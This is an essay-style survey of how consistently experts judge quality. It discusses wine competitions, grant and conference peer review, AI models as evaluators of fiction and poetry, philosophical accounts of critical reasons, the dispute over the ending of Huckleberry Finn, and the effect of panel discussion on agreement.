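Hesselberg and colleagues interpret their results using three kinds of noise distinguished by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between judges in how harsh they are overall. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges react to particular cases, as when one editor dislikes slow novels and another dislikes clever ones. Occasion noise is the difference between a judge's verdicts on the same case today and next week. Some pattern noise may be what Hume called blameless difference, but occasion noise cannot be, because it doesn't express a lasting view.

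Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, measured occasion noise directly. For *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), he had judges at the California State Fair taste about 30 wines at a time, with three of the glasses poured from the same bottle. He tested 65 to 70 judges a year for four years. Only about 10% of them consistently placed the identical wines in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze in one glass and a gold in another. Like the NeurIPS committees, the judges were more consistent about what they disliked.

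A year later Hodgson compared the results of 2,440 wines that had each entered more than three of 13 competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal in at least one competition, and 84% of those gold medallists won nothing in another. Some of this disagreement must reflect differences in taste between panels. But his first experiment showed that judges don't reliably match their own verdicts, so even judges with identical tastes would have disagreed a good deal.

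A similar experiment with novels would be harder, because a reader recognises a book on the second reading. The grant data cannot show how consistent each reviewer is, because they contain no second score from the same reviewer for the same application. As a result, nobody knows how much of the disagreement among literary critics or strategic advisers would remain if each were perfectly consistent.

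### AI judges of fiction

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their 14 tests to three AI models from 2023 and found almost no correlation between the models' answers and the experts'.

Sawicki and colleagues had much better results with poetry. They asked two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, to rank the 90 poems in batches of 15. Averaged over many batches, the models' quality rankings correlated with the prestige of the venue at 0.87 and 0.82 respectively, whereas the untrained readers had tended to prefer poems from less prestigious venues. However, some of the poems may have been in the models' training data, and the instructions asked them to include each poem's author and title in the answer, so the models may have judged partly by recognising names.

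The researchers also asked for separate rankings by innovativeness, meaning how much a poem differed from others the model had seen, and by similarity, defined as the opposite. Oddly, Claude 3 Opus ranked the poems from *Poetry* highest on both. It seems to have ranked the poems by one general impression, regardless of the question.

The newest evidence is less favourable. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared an AI judge with 115 readers on 100 stories from an internet forum and 100 by recent AI models. On the human stories, the AI judge's scores for surprise had a correlation of 0.01 with the readers'. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is largely a matter of detail. The readers gave the human and AI stories similar marks for creativity, 3.16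 and 3.27 out of 5, while the AI judge gave every AI story a 5.

One weakness of the study is that each story had only about two readers, and noisy ratings lower any correlation. If one reader's reliability were 0.25, even a judge who knew exactly what readers in general thought would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the average of two readers' ratings. Noise of that size can make a good judge look poor, but it does not explain a row of perfect scores. The more serious weakness is that Tutone and colleagues used only one AI judge, Llama 3.3, from 2024. The best models of late 2026 may do better, but they are not obviously reliable on research plans. In *TASTE* (2026), a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, the best model agreed with experts on 60% of paired proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

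Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, report over 94% agreement between two AI evaluators of literary quality. The evaluators scored 100 short stories for cultural, emotional and philosophical depth, and Wang and Zhou counted scores within half a point of each other on a five-point scale as agreement. Both evaluators were GPT-5-mini with different instructions.

This resembles Hodgson's test more than a comparison of two critics. It shows that the model gives similar scores when asked again, which many wine judges would fail to do. But two runs of one model share the model's misunderstandings, so their errors are not independent. A model that overrated ornate prose would overrate it both times. Sawicki and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.99 when they averaged ten repeated runs of each model on the same poems, but these figures have the same limitation. The *SAGE* paper also states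 in an appendix that the second evaluator received the first one's output, although it states the opposite in the main text.

Another check by Wang and Zhou gives more reason for doubt. They repeated the scoring but gave the evaluator only the title and author of each story, and told it to rely on what critics had written. The average score was 3.72, compared with 3.74 when it read the text. They suggest that judging a story by its text and by its reputation leads to the same verdict. But the evaluator also scored 20 AI-written stories from their titles, and those had no critical reputation. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they still need to compare the scores with those of human critics.

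### Whether disagreement shows that there is no fact

Someone might conclude from this disagreement that there is no fact about quality, reasoning that if merit were real, people with long training would detect it and their verdicts would converge.

Disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer, because noise produces disagreement even where there is plainly a fact. Two critics who are each right 80% of the time disagree on about a third of cases. Whether a patient will attempt suicide is a matter of fact, but clinicians predict it only slightly better than chance, according to an analysis of many studies cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). When a wine judge gives the same wine bronze at one tasting and gold at another, the difference comes from the judge.

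This reply shows only that disagreement is compatible with a fact, since noisy judges would also disagree if there were no fact. A better test would be to collect several verdicts from each judge on different days, average them, and compare the judges' averages. If the averages agreed, the original disagreement would have been due to noise. If they still differed, and each judge kept favouring the same kinds of book, noise would no longer be a good explanation, and one would have to turn to Hume's questions about practice and prejudice.

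Adding more judges would not settle whether there is a fact about quality, just as Kant thought that collecting votes could not settle a judgment of taste. Two large panels drawn from the same public will give a sweet wine nearly the same average score either way. The reasons judges give, and how consistently they apply them, are more informative than the percentage who agree.

### When the average is nobody's view

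Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers by AI models to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed written criteria that they had practised applying in a 90-minute session. Reliability for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit disorder, although the stakes were much higher for suicide.

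Reliability was lowest for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews, Expert C explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

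When one expert gives a score of 4 and another gives 2, the average is 3, which neither thought was right. A developer who trained a model toward that average would be following a standard that no psychiatrist in the study held. In Stanford's news article about the research, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that averaging steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all", however many experts take part.

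She seems to be right about this quality. The two psychiatrists were answering different questions, and more ratings would only have measured the gap between them more precisely. It is less clear how far her point applies to the other seven qualities. Three psychiatrists are too few to distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. Each also rated each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may have been the kind of inconsistency Hodgson found, which averaging does help with.

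Averaging works when judges make independent errors about the same thing. If one adviser expects the appliance maker to save £10 million in rent and another expects £14 million, £12 million is a sensible estimate. Under the earlier formula's assumptions, the majority vote of three critics who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time.

Averaging judges' views works badly when the judges want different things. Suppose one adviser would close all the shops to pay for the cheaper range, and another would keep them all and compete on service. Closing half the shops might leave the firm with too little money for the new range and too few shops to offer good service, so both advisers could reasonably prefer the other's plan to the compromise. Similarly, if one editor gives the family novel 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 1, the average suggests a mediocre book, which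 neither editor thinks it is. A publisher would learn more from the two scores and the reason for each, because it needs to judge whether its readers will put up with the slow chapters.

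## Whether cited passages can support a verdict on a whole work

The editor who would reject the family novel will probably cite something in it if she has to give a reason, such as the hundred slow pages in the middle. A particular passage, feature or step offered as a reason for a verdict on the whole is called a pointer. Debaters rely on pointers because a judge can look them up. But a judge may agree that the pages are slow and still not see why that makes the novel bad.

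### Isenberg's missing premise

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg addressed this problem in his essay "Critical Communication" (1949). He started from a widely held theory that divides a critic's argument into three parts.

1. The verdict is that a picture or poem is good.
2. The reason is that it has a certain quality.
3. The norm is that "any work which has that quality is pro tanto good", which means good to that extent.

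Without the norm, the verdict does not follow from the reason. "The middle is slow, so the novel is bad" works as an argument only if slowness makes novels worse. Isenberg concluded that, on this theory, a critic's reason is arbitrary unless it depends on some general claim.

But the general claims seem to be false. Cross gives the example of flatness in *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning*. The critic Clement Greenberg admired Piet Mondrian's grids of black lines and coloured rectangles for bringing out the flatness of the canvas. In a sculpture by Donald Judd, who is known for his boxes, flatness would be a fault. The qualifier "to that extent" does not help, because the Judd's flatness would itself be the fault, not a merit outweighed by some other fault.

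Critics do sometimes state a plausible norm. In 1943 Greenberg reviewed Mondrian's *Broadway Boogie Woogie*, in which lines of small coloured squares suggest the rhythm of jazz. He wrote that a great work has as much diversity as possible and as much unity as that diversity allows. He thought the rhythm in this painting hardly ever threatens to break out of the pattern around it, so the pattern dominates too easily. His verdict was "a little less than a masterpiece". The review contains all three of Isenberg's parts, but people who accept its norm still have to look at the painting to decide whether the rhythm strains against the pattern enough, and they can disagree.

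There seems to be a trade-off between how easily a description can be checked and how well it supports a verdict. Anyone can check that a painting is flat, but no general norm connects flatness with merit. "Too easily unified" does fit a norm, but only because it already contains much of the verdict, which makes it hard to check. Similarly, a debater can prove that nobody in the family novel dies, marries or leaves home for a hundred pages, but this is also true of some excellent books. If he says instead that the pages are lifeless, the judge will agree that lifelessness is a fault but will want to know whether the pages are in fact lifeless.

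### Looking for a rule

Monroe Beardsley, another American philosopher, thought that some norms hold for all the arts. Avcı (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, explains that Beardsley first narrowed the relevant reasons to those that cite features of the work itself. He set aside reasons about how a work came to be, such as the artist's intentions, because they do not show that the work is good. An artist can fully carry out a poor intention. He also set aside reasons about the audience's feelings, because they leave out what in the work caused those feelings.

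Beardsley knew that a feature can be a merit in one work and a defect in another. Exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, but a Cézanne still life is better without it. Still, he held that every such merit comes under one of the three general criteria of unity, complexity and intensity. A critic might fault a play for covering thirty years, for example, because so long a span weakens its unity. The criteria are tendencies, not strict laws, so a good work can have a fault, just as an apple can be good despite a worm in one small patch.

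He defended the three criteria by appealing to the purpose of art. In his view, a work has aesthetic value if it can give people an aesthetic experience, which is itself unified, complex and intense. The more of these qualities a work has, the greater the experience it can produce.

Avcı objects that "unity", "complexity" and "intensity" already express approval, much as "garish" expresses disapproval. If so, Beardsley's norms hold everywhere because his reasons already contain part of the verdict. The objection is only partly fair, since a critic can call a dull sermon perfectly unified without admiring it. A more practical difficulty is that the criteria can conflict. The slow chapters might make the family novel more complex but less intense, and Beardsley's list does not rank these qualities.

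The British philosopher Frank Sibley offered a weaker rule, that some qualities count in a work's favour by default, though context can turn them into faults. Wit is normally a merit, but witty scenes in a tragedy may weaken the feeling the rest of the play depends on, and then the wit is a fault. In a debate, showing that a novel is witty would count in its favour, and the opponent would have to explain why wit does harm in this novel. That is useful, but only someone who knows the rest of the book can tell whether the opponent's explanation is right. Sibley's rule helps least with plain features like flatness or slowness, which do not count either way by default.

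Particularists give up the search for norms and hold that a feature can be a merit in one work without implying anything about other works. (Philosophers dispute whether Sibley was a particularist.) Particularism fits how critics behave, since few would accept that praising one slow novel commits them to praising the next. But it makes a reason hard to tell from an excuse. Suppose an editor rejects one novel for its slow middle and publishes a friend's novel that is just as slow. She may have noticed a real difference between them, or she may be doing the friend a favour. If asked for the difference, she can name one, and a particularist cannot then demand that she treat that difference the same way in a third book. The judge would have to read both novels to see whether the difference matters.

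### Pointers as directions for looking

Isenberg concluded that critics' reasons were never meant to prove verdicts. His example is Ludwig Goldscheider's description of El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*, a painting of two saints lowering a dead nobleman into his grave. Goldscheider describes a "wavelike contour" along the figures in the lower half. It rises and falls steeply around a monk in grey on the left, curves around the saints in yellow, and rises and falls steeply again around a priest on the right.

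A critic who praises a painting's wavy outline has not given a reason to admire it, since plenty of poor pictures have one too. According to Isenberg, the phrase gives the viewer "directions for perceiving", in this case to follow a line and ignore colours and masses for the moment. If the directions work, the viewer sees something in the painting that the words do not describe, and shares with the critic what Isenberg calls "sameness of vision". A critic can also name something that people have already felt. A reader who found a book monotonous without knowing why may recognise the cause when a critic mentions its "piled-up clauses, endless sentences, repetitious diction".

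On this view, a viewer who follows the contour and feels nothing has not made a mistake in reasoning. The contour is unlike the key in Hume's cask, which convinced even people who could not taste the iron. Many philosophers therefore complained that Isenberg had separated criticism from reasoning. If a critic only tries to make others see what she sees, by whatever means work, it is unclear why the result should count as justified.

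Robert Hopkins replied in 2007 that it is possible to argue for a perception. Some perceptions support others. For example, seeing the delicacy of the figures in a Botticelli helps a viewer see that the painting is prissy. The critic supplies the first perceptions as something like premises, and the viewer reaches the last one as a conclusion. Hopkins recognized that the critic might simply cause the viewer to see prissiness without giving any reason to see it. Cross remarks that a blow to the head or a special pair of glasses might do the same, and doubts that Hopkins has an answer.

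A debate makes this difficulty worse, because a debater's job is to make the judge see a quality whether or not the painting justifies it. If he says "prissy" often enough, the judge may start to see it. The judge could partly guard against this by looking for further signs of prissiness that nobody has mentioned. The opponent could also describe the same figures differently, perhaps as reserved, and the judge could then check which description still fits after a second look.

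Paul Ziff thought that a critic's reasons support doing something with a work rather than believing something about it, and that philosophers had therefore been looking for the wrong kind of conclusion. On his view, a painting is good if contemplating it in the relevant way is worthwhile for its own sake, and a reason is any fact that makes it so. It is worthwhile to attend to contours in Florentine paintings, but to balanced masses in Venetian ones, which have few contours. Similarly, calling a Mondrian flat suggests looking at it with attention to space and depth. This requires no general norm about flatness, because the advice concerns one painting.

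Cross revives this account and extends it to activities other than looking. A critic who points out the rich inner lives of George Eliot's characters invites the reader to empathise with them. A critic may also recommend learning some history, or comparing a Turner seascape with older landscapes. Some recommendations suit only certain people, as when an opera critic writes for lovers of Wagner. Cross thinks this is an advantage of the account, because advice can easily suit some people and not others, while it would be odd to say that a fact is evidence for only some people.

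Hopkins objected that this makes criticism too much like entertainment. A comedian could show an audience how to enjoy an aria by finding it ridiculous, but a critic is supposed to reveal the work's true nature, including its weaknesses. Cross answers that criticism covers only ways of engaging that belong to appreciating something as art, but admits he has no full account of which ways those are. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use his theory to settle disputes, because critics who disagree about a book often disagree about which way of reading it is appropriate.

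On this theory, pointers may still be useful in a debate. Cross accepts that reviews aim at a verdict, and that if a work rewards a certain way of engaging with it, this is good evidence of its value. A debater defending the family novel could advise the judge to read the slow chapters as a record of what the children will later remember. If the judge tries this and finds the chapters rewarding, she has evidence in the book's favour. A debater attacking the novel has a harder job, because even if one way of reading it fails, another might succeed.

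### Judging a book from extracts

All these uses of a pointer assume that the judge can look at the work. Many philosophers have accepted the acquaintance principle, which holds that an aesthetic judgment must rest on first-hand experience of the thing judged. Kant held a version of it. He wrote that if a poem failed to please him, he would stop his ears against any critic who tried to prove its beauty from rules. Beardsley disagreed, since he thought the critic's aim was to get people to acknowledge that a poem is good, whether or not they like it. They could presumably do that without reading it.

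Some philosophers go further than Kant and say that people cannot even understand what a critic says about a work they have not experienced themselves. Page (2025) rejects this in *Aesthetic Communication*. Someone who has seen graceful dancing can understand a critic who says that last night's ballet was graceful. People can also reasonably take an expert's word that a novel is moving or a film is worth seeing.

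Page thinks that communication usually fails only when a critic tries to say what is distinctive about a particular work. His example is the art historian T. J. Clark's account of Nicolas Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake*. Clark finds the painting's balance in a woman on a path, whose "beckoning lightness" lets the picture make room for the darkness of the snake and the corpse. A reader who has never seen the painting learns that it is balanced, but cannot tell whether the light makes up for the darkness or merely exists beside it. A reader looking at the painting can see that light falls on the woman, that she is gesturing to a running man, and that the man is still staring at the corpse. The balance lies in the relations among all of these, not in any single part. Page adds that the reader also needs to know how Clark understands the rest of the picture.

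The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. That was sensible for a question such as who stole the money. But a judge asked whether the story is good would have read only some passages, not the whole story. She could tell whether a quoted sentence is clumsy or a joke is funny on its own, but not whether a chapter is too long, because a short extract from a tedious chapter need not be tedious.

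The choice of extracts is also a problem. Suppose ten of a novel's 2,000 paragraphs are clumsy. A debater attacking the novel can quote all ten accurately, but a judge who read 20 paragraphs at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Random samples would therefore help check claims about how common a fault is, though they would reveal little about the plot or the ending.

This judge also cannot rely on an expert's word, as Page allows for simple claims. One debater says the novel is moving, the other says it is not, and each may be saying so only because the experimenter assigned that side. To reach a verdict on a whole novel, the judge needs to read it. AI judges can now read a novel in full, which removes the problem of selection, but it is much less clear whether they have the kind of experience that the acquaintance principle requires.

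### The ending of *Huckleberry Finn*

One of the best-known disputes in American criticism shows how much citing passages can settle when both sides have read the whole book. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck runs away from his violent father and floats down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. They miss Cairo, Illinois, from which Jim could have reached freedom, and drift farther south. Huck believes that helping a slave escape is a sin. In chapter 31 he writes a letter that would return Jim to his owner, then says "All right, then, I'll go to hell" and tears it up.

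In the closing chapters, Jim is a captive on a farm. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer, who led the boys' games at the start of the book, reappears and offers to help free him. Tom could do it quickly, but he insists on a long escape copied from adventure stories and fills Jim's hut with rats and snakes for atmosphere. Tom finally reveals that Jim was already free, because his owner, Miss Watson, had died and freed him in her will.

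Lionel Trilling, in 1948, and T. S. Eliot, in 1950, defended this ending in introductions to new editions of the novel. Trilling had some misgivings, but he thought Huck needed some device to let him stop being a hero and return to obscurity. Eliot, who was more confident, thought that neither a happy nor a tragic ending would suit Huck, and that it was right for the mood to "bring us back to that of the beginning" (Keane, 2017).

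Leo Marx's 1953 essay "Mr. Eliot, Mr. Trilling, and Huckleberry Finn" attacked both critics. He thought the novel was about a quest for freedom and that the ending betrayed that quest. *A Re-evaluation of the Structure of Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (Shahsar, 1976) summarises his case. Huck, who had learned to judge right and wrong for himself, becomes Tom's assistant. Jim, who had been an individual on the raft, becomes a submissive comic figure. Miss Watson, the person he was running from, frees him, and the journey has nothing to do with it.

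Isenberg's three parts fit the dispute well.

| | Eliot | Marx |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The ending is right | The ending fails |
| Reason | It returns to the mood of the opening | It undoes what Huck and Jim became on the river |
| Norm | An ending should complete the shape of the book | An ending should follow from the book's theme and characters |

Both norms are plausible, and both are about unity. Marx did not deny that the ending makes the book symmetrical, but he objected that this unity was "imposed upon the novel" at the expense of its characters and theme. So both men could accept Beardsley's criterion and still disagree about which kind of unity matters more in this book.

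A reader can check many of the claims in the dispute. Marx says the ending takes up almost a fifth of the text, and anyone can count the pages after deciding where the ending starts. Other claims need correcting. Keane describes the slapstick as taking place at Jim's "uncomplaining expense", but in chapter 38 Jim threatens to leave if Tom brings him a rattlesnake, and Tom settles for garter snakes. Shahsar reports Marx's complaint that Twain never tries to explain why Miss Watson changed her mind, but Tom explains in chapter 42 that she was ashamed of having planned to sell Jim down the river.

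These corrections are valid, but they do little to defend the ending. Jim successfully refuses the rattlesnake but still has to live with rats and spiders. One second-hand remark about Miss Watson's shame, reported after her death, is weak justification for the event that decides the plot. Marx could admit both mistakes and still make his objections, only slightly less strongly.

A pointer to a passage can even be wrong without harming the argument it supports. Shahsar illustrates Jim's bravery on the raft by saying that Jim scolds Huck for putting a rattlesnake in his bed as a joke. In the novel, Huck hides the evidence so that Jim won't find out who did it. But Jim does rebuke Huck in chapter 15, after they lose each other in fog and Huck tries to persuade him that he dreamed it, so Shahsar could have cited that passage for the same point. A judge who scored a debate by counting errors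 would still penalise Marx's side for the mistake.

Some facts about the book are easy to verify but have little bearing on the verdict. The Mark Twain Project's *Explanatory Notes* record that Twain twice stopped work on the novel, once for four years and once for three. These breaks could explain how a poor ending came about, but they do not show that the ending is poor. Beardsley objected to reasons drawn from a work's origins on the same grounds. Nor would the breaks count against Eliot's view that the ending is right, because he thought its rightness was perhaps "unconscious art".

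### One chapter, two verdicts

The two sides often cite the same pages. Eliot reads the ending as a return to the opening chapters. Marx's side points out that Huck has already had enough of Tom's make-believe by chapter 3, when the Arabs and elephants Tom promised him turn out to be a Sunday-school picnic. If Huck rejected these games at the start, his return to them looks like a defeat.

Eliot also thought the river gives the book its form, and one of his examples was that it keeps Huck and Jim from landing at Cairo. Marx answered that the river can supply motion but not purpose, and that it carries a man escaping from slavery deeper into slave country.

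The fog chapter is the most awkward for Eliot because he chose it as the best illustration of how Huck and Jim feel about each other. After Jim's rebuke, Huck takes 15 minutes to bring himself to apologise. Eliot thought this showed Huck learning that he cannot play practical jokes as other boys do and must bear "the responsibility of a man". Keane asks how Eliot could see this and still approve of a practical joke on Jim that lasts for chapters.

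The other side has even cited the torn letter, which most critics treat as the moral centre of the novel. An essay in VQR, a literary quarterly, discusses the critic James M. Cox's argument that Huck goes wrong here, because in deciding to free Jim as a matter of principle he gives up his own nature and takes on the role of Tom Sawyer. On that reading, Tom's return is what should come next. The essay calls the reading perverse but says that critics have to answer it.

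Later defenders accept nearly everything Marx said about the closing chapters and draw the opposite conclusion. Marx found them tedious, but an essay in Numéro Cinq (2011) replies that the tedium is deliberate. Twain used to repeat a bad joke to lecture audiences until they laughed, and in these chapters he keeps repeating the fact of Jim's enslavement until readers can hardly bear it. *Flaws as Meta-Merits* compares the ending with American history after the Civil War, when the country also made moral progress and then lost much of it. The reader's frustration might then be part of what makes the book good.

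This defence is clever, but it could excuse almost any dull chapter in a book about injustice. It needs textual evidence that the book treats Tom's game as cruel or absurd. There is some evidence in Huck's remark at the end that Tom went to all that trouble to free a man who was already free, but one remark does not show that the joke needed so many chapters.

Marx seems to have the better of the exchange with Eliot on only one point, length. Eliot's norm would justify bringing Tom back, but a return of two chapters would have completed the circle just as well as one that fills a fifth of the book. Eliot's best reply was to ask what other ending would have been right. Marx suggested leaving Huck and Jim's fate in doubt, so that their quest would be unsuccessful but not abandoned. Some readers will find this more honest than Twain's ending, and others will find it unsatisfying, as Marx expected.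 Readers can't settle which ending is better by citing passages, because Marx's ending was never written.

### What a pointer can and cannot prove

The claims in this dispute differ in how much a pointer can do for them.

| Claim | What a pointer can do | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tom knew all along that Jim was free | Prove it | Look up the passage |
| The farce makes Jim less of a person | Show where to look | Read those chapters beside the earlier ones |
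| The ending seriously damages the novel | Supply some of the considerations | Weigh them against everything else in the book |

Cited passages are most effective at refuting sweeping claims and much weaker at supporting them. If a debater says that Jim never objects to Tom's plans, one line from chapter 38 disproves the claim. Ten passages in which Jim submits would not prove it, because he may act differently elsewhere.

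For claims like the one about Jim's character, a cited passage helps the judge notice something, but two honest readers may notice different things. In chapter 40, Tom has a bullet in his leg, and Jim gives up his chance to escape so that a doctor can treat him. One reader may see the most generous act in the book, while another may see a man whom the story has taught to put a white boy's needs before his own freedom. Critics disagree about whether the scene is ironic. Quoting it can do little more than give the judge a reason to reread the chapter.

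A verdict on a whole work requires weighing its parts against each other. Two readers could agree that the ending of *Huckleberry Finn* is tedious and that it diminishes Jim, and one might still call the novel a masterpiece because of what comes before. Many admirers of the book take this view, including the critic Bernard DeVoto, who wrote that no English novel had a "more abrupt or more chilling descent". If a debater proves many facts about the last chapters, a judge may feel that the debater has proved the verdict too. It would help if the debaters said which facts they both accept and then argued only about how much those facts matter.

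### A flawed step in a business plan

A cited detail can often give the judge more support for a verdict on a plan than on a work of art. Suppose an opponent of the appliance maker's plan to close its shops produces the leases and shows that several run for two more years, at a total cost of £5 million that the plan has left out. The judge can check this by reading the leases. The judge can also apply the kind of norm that Isenberg could not find for paintings, because an unexpected cost makes any plan worse, other things being equal.

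Even so, the error does not settle whether the plan is sound. Without the extra rent, the plan's average gain was £18 million. The rent lowers the possible gain from £50 million to £45 million and raises the possible loss from £30 million to £35 million. If the chance of success is still 60%, the average gain is now:

0.6 × £45 million − 0.4 × £35 million = £13 million

The plan is still a good bet for a firm that can survive losing £35 million, but the error may be a decisive reason to reject it if the firm could survive losing £30 million but not £35 million. The judge can check the size of the firm's reserves, a fact that has no equivalent in the dispute about *Huckleberry Finn*.

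The opponent might then argue that customers like to open an oven's door before buying it, so closing the shops will drive them to rivals. With the extra rent included, the plan makes money on average only if its chance of success is above about 44%, so the judge has to decide whether closing the shops would lower that chance from 60% to below 44%. The debaters can cite surveys and other firms that closed their shops, but those firms had different customers and rivals. The judge can't use the leases to decide how far those firms' results apply to this one.

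## Whether discussion brings judges closer to a shared answer

Two editors who disagree about a family novel could talk it over until they agree. One may have convinced the other that the ending needs the slow chapters, or the junior editor may have given in to the senior one. Either way, the publisher will probably trust the verdict more because both editors gave it.

Agreement across groups is a more useful measure than agreement within them, because a second pair of editors would help to tell these cases apart. If they read the same novel, discuss it separately and reach the same verdict as the first pair, both pairs may have noticed something in the book. If the editors within each pair agree but the two pairs contradict each other, at least one pair agreed for some other reason.

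Agreement between groups can rise after discussion even if the judges have learned nothing from it. Suppose two panels of three editors score many novels, and before discussion any two editors' scores have a correlation of about 0.25. Each panel then discusses the novels and settles on one score for each, so agreement within panels is perfect. If the most forceful member always wins, and she judges no better than the others, the correlation between panels stays at about 0.25. If each panel takes the average of its members' first scores, the correlation rises to about 0.5, although nobody has learned anything about the novels. Only a figure above 0.5 would suggest that the editors had corrected each other's mistakes. The correlation could also fall if discussion leads one panel to value something that the other never considers.

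### What panels do to scores

*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises four earlier studies, published between 2000 and 2017, in which separate groups discussed the same material. One was about the quality of hospital care and the other three were about applications for research funding. Discussion raised agreement within groups, but it did not raise agreement across groups and often lowered it.

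Simple averaging within panels would explain part of this pattern, because a panel's average score would be no more reliable after the discussion than before, but it cannot explain a fall in reliability. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020), the latest of the four studies, offers one possible reason for the fall. Reviewers spend part of the discussion policing each other's use of the scale, with remarks such as "your comments are meaner than your score". A reviewer who hears this may change the number without changing her opinion of the proposal, and each panel can end up with its own idea of what a 2 means.

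Other research compares a panel's scores before and after discussion. This shows how much discussion changes the scores, but not whether it improves them. In *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010) examined 1,395 applications to the US National Institutes of Health that 61 panels had discussed. Three assigned reviewers first scored each application from 1 (best) to 5. The full panel, usually 20 to 35 people, then discussed it and voted.

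The average score before the meeting had a correlation of 0.78 with the final one, and 80% of final scores fell within the range set by the three reviewers. The rules encouraged panel members to stay within that range, because the assigned reviewers announced their scores to the panel and anyone who wanted to vote more than half a point outside their range had to explain why. For about 13% of applications, the score moved by at least 0.15 and ended in roughly the top quarter, where such a change could affect funding. One application's score improved from 2.60 to 1.43. The panel may have recognised a merit that the three reviewers had missed, or one member's enthusiasm may have swayed the others, and only a second panel could have shown which.

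Like debate judges, many members of these panels vote after hearing others argue, in this case the assigned reviewers, and some have not read the proposal. Gallo and colleagues surveyed 671 scientists who had recently served on a panel, and 88% thought the discussions were fair and balanced. But one respondent suspected that members without an assignment choose the reviewer or the argument "they like more" and vote accordingly. Only 9% of the scientists who received the survey answered it, and their sense of fairness is weak evidence anyway, because members of two panels that reached opposite verdicts could both think their discussions were fair.

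Sometimes judges disagree little even before discussion. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals to a large European research programme. Three raters scored each proposal separately on a scale from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a score. Before the meeting, each rater's score was typically only about five points from the average of the three. Reliability was 0.67. Even if that figure describes the average of three raters, the reliability of a single rater would be about 0.40, roughly double what most grant studies find.

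The agreed scores correlated at 0.957 with the earlier averages, and only 1.5% of proposals moved by ten points or more. Even when one rater had disagreed sharply with the other two, the agreed score was usually close to the average of all three, so the raters seem mostly to have compromised. Compromise is sensible if the dissenter had made an ordinary estimation error. But if she had noticed a fatal flaw, the proposal deserved a much lower score, and if she had misread a page, her score should not have counted. We cannot tell from the Marie Curie figures how often either happened, because the same three people scored before and after.

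### Does the first speaker decide?

One suspected cause of false agreement is herding, in which people follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested for it at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, with 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers. They chose borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed, since any effect should be largest there.

Reviewers had already written their reviews and scored each paper from 1 to 6. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion, and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They made both requests for every paper so that the same kinds of people would take part in each half. They told reviewers about the experiment only after it was over.

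Not everyone complied, but the first speaker's original score still differed greatly between the halves, averaging 4.03 in one and 2.76 in the other. If reviewers herded, the conference should have accepted more papers from the half where discussions opened favourably. It accepted 21% of those and 25% of the others, which is the opposite of what herding would produce, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

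Reviewers of the same paper gave more similar scores after discussion. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 1.1 before discussion and fell by about 0.2 in both halves. First speakers moved toward the average of the original scores and the other reviewers moved toward the first speakers, so the mean score barely changed. The trial could not measure agreement across groups because no second group discussed the same papers. Stelmakh and colleagues say that the source of the false agreement in earlier studies is still unknown.

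The result is reassuring about one danger, but the conditions were favourable. The reviewers did not know each other's names, exchanged about four messages per paper, and had committed to a score before reading anyone else's. A panel that forms its first impressions aloud, with the most eminent member speaking first, might behave differently, as might a judge who hears two debaters before forming any view of the novel.

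### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most detailed recent test of agreement across groups comes from AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports the judgments of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. They evaluated 135 short research proposals written by an AI model, in sets of three. The proposals in each set answered the same question, such as what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for.

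Four researchers read each set. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical AI-written idea, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence in their judgment of the set as weak, medium or strong. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They spent about six minutes per proposal alone and four in discussion.

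Whenever a researcher scored one proposal above another in the same set, Baig and colleagues checked whether the members of the other pair ranked the two proposals the same way. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
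| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

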